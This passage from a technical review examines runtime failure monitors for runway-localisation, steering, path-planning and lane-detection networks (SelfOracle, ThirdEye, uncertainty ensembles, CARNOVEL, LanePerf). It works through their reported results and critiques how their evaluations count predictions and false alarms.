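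Detecting a missing runway would still be useful. The network relies on an earlier program to find the runway and crop the image around it, and will output four corners even if that program makes a mistake. The feature check should catch such mistakes.

The check may not catch errors on images that do show a runway. The network's mean error on the test images was 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median. Valentin and colleagues attribute this gap to images where the runway is heavily hidden or partly outside the frame. Comparing the check's output with the error on each test image would show whether it predicts large errors, and would require no new data.

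Parallel runways are probably a harder case. About 64% of the images come from airports that have them, and the researchers paint a small coloured square in the corner of each such image to mark which runway the network should locate. If the network located the wrong one, that runway's edges and threshold markings would all be present, and the check would accept an estimate that is wrong by the distance between the two runways.

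## Results from lane keeping and steering

Many lane-keeping networks output a steering angle directly from a camera image, without estimating a position. One example is DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network trained to copy recordings of human drivers. The angle can be wrong, but there is no true state to compare it with. Researchers have therefore mostly tested monitors by checking whether the car crashed or left the road.

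### Steering errors and lane departures

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, do not count wrong steering angles because the best angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and because even with a reference angle it would be hard to say how large a difference makes an error. A network might take the same bend at one angle at 60 mph and half that angle at 30 mph.

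A wrong angle also need not cause a departure, because the next frame lets the network correct it. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L whose front wheels point δ to one side changes its heading at the rate

(v / L) tan δ

Suppose the speed v is 13.4 m/s (30 mph), the wheelbase L is 2.7 m and the network steers ten times a second. A steering error of 5 degrees on a single frame turns the car by about 2.5 degrees, and it starts to drift sideways at 0.58 m/s. The following frames show the road at a slight angle. If the network gradually straightens the car over the next second, the car ends up about 0.3 m to the side.

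If every steering angle were wrong by half a degree in the same direction and nothing corrected the error, the car would be 0.29 t² metres off its path after t seconds. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it would cross the line after 1.7 seconds. In practice the network detects the growing offset and steers against it. If it adds one degree of steering per metre of offset, the car settles 0.5 m from the centre of the lane. If it adds half a degree per metre, the car settles 1 m from the centre, with its wheels over the line.

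With an error bound of 2 degrees, the first car violates the bound but stays in its lane, while the second can leave its lane without violating it. The bound would have to be about 0.4 degrees to protect the second car. Noise that pushes the angle alternately left and right mostly cancels out, but the errors add up when a low sun shifts every angle the same way.

Researchers have since tested monitors on steering networks, a planner that outputs a path, and a lane detector. None of the studies below measured violations of a stated error bound. Their crash and departure labels resemble the closed-loop failure labels that Chakraborty and colleagues used for taxiing. Chen and colleagues also built their saliency-map monitor for a steering network, but they tested only whether it could tell one set of images from another.

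### SelfOracle

Stocco and Calzana's monitor, SelfOracle, uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on images of normal driving. It averages the error over the last few frames so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

The threshold comes from the training images alone. If the errors at individual pixels are roughly normally distributed, the reconstruction error roughly follows a gamma distribution:

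f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) exp(−βx) / Γ(α)

In one example the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, for an average error of 0.038. To accept false alarms 1% of the time, the engineer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the fitted curve, about 0.065.

The test ran three steering networks on three tracks in Udacity's driving simulator. Each network drove each track in sunshine, in four unusual conditions (a day-night cycle, rain, snow and fog) and in three combinations of these. Each of the 72 simulations lasted two laps, at up to 30 mph. The bad weather grew and faded in 60-second cycles. Whenever the car crashed or left the road, the simulator put it back on the road.

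To test whether SelfOracle could predict these events in advance, the researchers cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A prediction counted as correct if the monitor raised an alarm in the window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the event. Later alarms did not count. The researchers ignored the 60 frames after each event, while the car recovered, which left 526 events to predict.

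The table gives the results for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions.

| | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Events predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False-alarm rate, unusual conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False-alarm rate, sunshine | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Precision, unusual conditions | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions for predicting 77% of events. In its results, however, the threshold that predicted 77% of events had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in sunshine.

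For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the input check from an earlier system, DeepRoad, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The rebuilt check predicted 33% of events with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

The fitted threshold was evidently far too high for a recurrent autoencoder, which predicts each frame from the previous ones. Its AUROC was 0.915, almost as high as the variational version's 0.924, but at the 5% setting it predicted only 10% of events and raised no false alarms in sunshine.

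The sunny laps could be used only to measure false alarms, because the researchers had trained the three networks until they could drive several laps in sunshine without a crash or departure. The test therefore contained no failures in familiar conditions that the monitor could miss.

### How prediction windows raise apparent success

Counting by window raises recall, just as counting by run raises the false-alarm rate, because more frames give more chances for an alarm. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 3% of frames, independently of each other, would raise at least one in 60% of 30-frame windows and so be credited with predicting 60% of crashes. The comparison is fair only if harmless driving is also cut into windows of the same length, as Stocco and Calzana did, because the random monitor would then have a false-alarm rate of 60% too.

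But they also left some false alarms out of the count. They assume an alarm starts a recovery procedure, so further false alarms in the windows right after it have no effect, and they exclude those windows. This seems to affect the results a lot. One autoencoder never raised an alarm at the stricter threshold, and its results cover 16,242 harmless windows. The variational autoencoder's results at the looser threshold cover only 8,649.

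If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeated false alarms, as the rule implies, the score was above the threshold in 53% of harmless windows rather than the published 11.9%. Precision would then be about 4.5%, compared with the 3.1% of all windows that came before an event. The published rate is more useful for counting how often the monitor interrupts a trip, but 53% is closer to the share of bad-weather driving time the car would lose.

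The researchers expected prediction to get harder further ahead of an event, but the area under the precision-recall curve hardly fell even at 60 frames, or about six seconds, ahead. They warn that this may be because the weather on their tracks worsens smoothly by design.

An alarm that stayed on throughout heavy rain could predict crashes during the rain six or even fifteen seconds ahead, although the monitor had detected only the rain. Pooling clear and foggy frames creates the same problem. A similar remedy here is to compare windows before a crash with windows without a crash in equally heavy rain.

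### Attention maps and model uncertainty on the same runs

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with three monitors that use a steering network's internal workings or the spread of its outputs:

- ThirdEye, which Stocco and others introduced in 2022, computes a saliency map for the steering angle, called an attention map. The version tested here scores how much this map changes over time.
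- Dropout runs the network many times, each time with random units switched off, and uses the variance of the angles.
- An ensemble uses the variance of the angles from several separately trained networks.

All the monitors scored the same recordings from the Udacity simulator, which contain 265 failures. The recordings fall into three groups. In the first, DAVE-2 drove in extreme weather or darkness. In the second, it drove in milder rain, fog and snow. In the third, versions of the network with deliberately introduced training faults drove in sunshine. The third group tests crash prediction in familiar weather, which none of the other studies did.

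The researchers checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure. Earlier work had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. Each cell gives the share of failures predicted, then the precision, averaged over the three lead times.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95%, 72% | 84%, 44% | 57%, 65% |
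| ThirdEye | 94%, 19% | 75%, 12% | 95%, 43% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96%, 22% | 83%, 26% | 95%, 63% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100%, 42% | 89%, 91% | 92%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 90%, 91% | 93%, 98% |

The novelty score did best where the weather changed the image most. In extreme weather, it had higher precision than the ensemble of five and almost the same recall. When the networks were faulty and the weather was sunny, it missed 43% of failures, while every monitor based on attention or uncertainty missed less than 10%.

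SelfOracle predicted 82% of the faulty networks' failures one second ahead, 49% two seconds ahead and 41% three seconds ahead. The weather and the track were familiar, so the alarms most likely came late because they responded to the car's position. As the car drifts towards the roadside, the camera records views that are rare in the training data. Such an alarm can still help, but it comes after the steering errors that made the image novel.

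The ensemble's success on the faulty networks also needs careful interpretation. The recordings came from earlier work, and Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensemble, keeping only those that could drive several laps without a failure. The ensemble's variance therefore measures how much these healthy networks disagreed about frames recorded while a faulty one was driving. This is useful, but it differs from a network's uncertainty about its own output. The test also contained no familiar scenes on which the healthy networks all made the same mistake.

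The researchers also picked the best set-ups and thresholds using the same recordings on which they report results. They tried 63 dropout settings and 30 ensembles. This favours the methods with more settings to choose from, although the ensembles did well at all five thresholds. The researchers also describe false alarms inconsistently. They write in the method section that they counted them on sunny runs, but in the results section that they measured precision in anomalous conditions.

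To rank the monitors, Grewal and colleagues used a version of F1 called F3, which gives much more weight to recall:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. On this measure, the average scores were 0.94 for the ensemble of 50, 0.90 for the ensemble of five, 0.76 for dropout, 0.75 for SelfOracle and 0.66 for ThirdEye. The measure is lenient towards false alarms. If a quarter of all windows came before a failure, a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 0.77.

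DAVE-2 is so small that computation, the usual objection to ensembles, was not a problem here. Five networks took 2.5 ms per image on an ordinary processor and fifty took 17.7 ms, compared with 12.8 ms for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was by far the slowest because it computes a map for every image. An ensemble of larger perception networks would need much more computation.

### CARNOVEL: uncertainty before a crash

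Some driving networks output a path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller turns into steering and braking. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARNOVEL, a benchmark that tests such planners on unfamiliar roads. The planners learn from an autopilot in one town of the CARLA simulator, then drive on roundabouts, hills and sharp or unusual turns, none of which the town contains.

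Their own planner consists of several networks. Each network k gives the probability density q_k(y | x) that an expert driver would take the path y after seeing the scene x. The uncertainty score is the variance of the logarithm across the networks:

u(y) = Var_k [ log q_k(y | x) ]

If three networks give a path log densities of −2, −3 and −2.5, the variance is about 0.17. If they give −2, −30 and −9, it is about 142. A monitor that used only the first network would score both scenes the same, because that network gives −2 each time.

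The benchmark's detection score is the correlation between a planner's uncertainty and its infractions (accidents and broken traffic rules) over a four-second window. To compare two scores, the researchers collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each planner and recorded the planner's score four seconds before the crash. They report that the variance was a useful warning, but the negative log-likelihood from an earlier single-network planner could not detect the crashes.

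Each score came from its own planner's crashes, so the two scores were not compared on the same runs. Crash scenes also show only how many crashes a threshold would miss. Counting false alarms requires scenes in which the car drove safely on unfamiliar roads. There are plenty of these, since the researchers' planners completed 84% to 98% of the trials on novel turns and hills, but only about 40% at novel roundabouts.

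Filos and colleagues mention two earlier planners that were trained in one town and completed nearly every trip in a second, but succeeded in only 8% and 20% of trials at roundabouts. Alarms triggered by any unfamiliar road would have been mostly false in the second town and mostly correct at the roundabouts.

The planner also uses the disagreement between networks to choose its path. One version scores each path by the lowest density that any network assigns to it and picks the path with the highest score, so a low density from a single network can rule a path out. It succeeded in 42% of the roundabout trials. In an extended version, the car requests help from an expert when the variance across the networks exceeds a threshold, and learns from the answer. The researchers set this threshold on validation data to allow a chosen share of missed crashes. This resembles calibrating on violations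 but provides no guarantee for new runs.

### LanePerf: estimating accuracy without labels

A lane detector finds the lane markings in an image, and a separate controller steers by them. In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well a detector works in new conditions without labelling any images from those conditions. A lane predicted by their detector, CLRNet, counts as correct if its IoU with the true lane exceeds 0.5. They measured CLRNet's F1 on each recording of about 200 consecutive frames, and the methods they tested had to predict that F1.

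The detector was trained three times, each time on one kind of recording from OpenLane, a public collection of road scenes. The table gives the true F1 on held-out recordings of the same kind and on recordings of the other kinds.

| Training recordings | Familiar conditions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Residential areas | 0.60 | Highway 0.60, suburbs 0.57, city 0.41, car parks 0.37 |
| Clear weather | 0.61 | Fog 0.63, cloudy 0.55, overcast 0.54, rain 0.47 |
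| Daytime | 0.63 | Night 0.61, dawn or dusk 0.56 |

The detector did slightly better in fog than in the clear weather it had trained on, and almost as well at night as by day. The foggy recordings may show easier roads, since nobody filmed the same streets in both conditions. The results in familiar conditions matter as much for a monitor, because an F1 of about 0.6 means that many lane errors occur on ordinary recordings.

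Wu and colleagues adapted five known methods to this task. The simplest averages the detector's confidence over all the lanes it reports. One variant adds a fixed correction to that average, and another is Average Thresholded Confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues. A fourth uses energy. The fifth is a novelty score for whole recordings, the Fréchet distance between the lane features of the training images and those of the new recording:

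‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr( Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_s Σ_t)^½ )

μ_s and Σ_s are the mean and covariance of the training features, and μ_t and Σ_t are those of the new recording's features. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A line fitted to familiar recordings converts the distance into an estimate of F1.

LanePerf, the researchers' own method, trains a small network to predict F1 from CLIP features and the detector's lane features, using labels only from familiar recordings. The table shows averages over ten new conditions.

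| Method | Average error in the estimated F1 | Rank correlation with the true F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LanePerf | 0.117 | 0.727 |
| Average confidence | 0.130 | 0.669 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.168 | 0.628 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 0.183 | 0.635 |
| Energy | 0.213 | 0.559 |

Plain confidence beat the distance on both measures, as it usually beat novelty scores on classifier errors. The gap was largest at night, when the distance had an average error of 0.190 and confidence had 0.098. Darkness probably changes the features a lot, but it lowered the detector's F1 by only 0.02.

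LanePerf had the smallest error in eight of the ten conditions, though plain confidence did better on highways and at night. LanePerf did worse with only the image features, which contain no information from the detector, than with the lane features. The scene's appearance alone was therefore not enough to predict how well the detector would perform.

The image features helped when the detector reported no lanes, which can be a failure or the correct output for a road without markings. In one recording of a car making a turn, there were no lanes and the detector reported none. With no detections to average, the average-confidence method estimated a score of zero, whereas LanePerf's estimate was closer to the true score.

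An engineer could use these estimates to choose which recordings people should label first. They are much less suitable as an alarm, because a brief failure barely changes the score of a whole recording. For example, if every frame shows four lanes and the detector usually has an F1 of 0.60, missing every lane for ten frames out of 200 lowers the recording's F1 only to about 0.58. That drop is much smaller than LanePerf's average error, but ten frames without a detected lane may be long enough for a car to leave the road.
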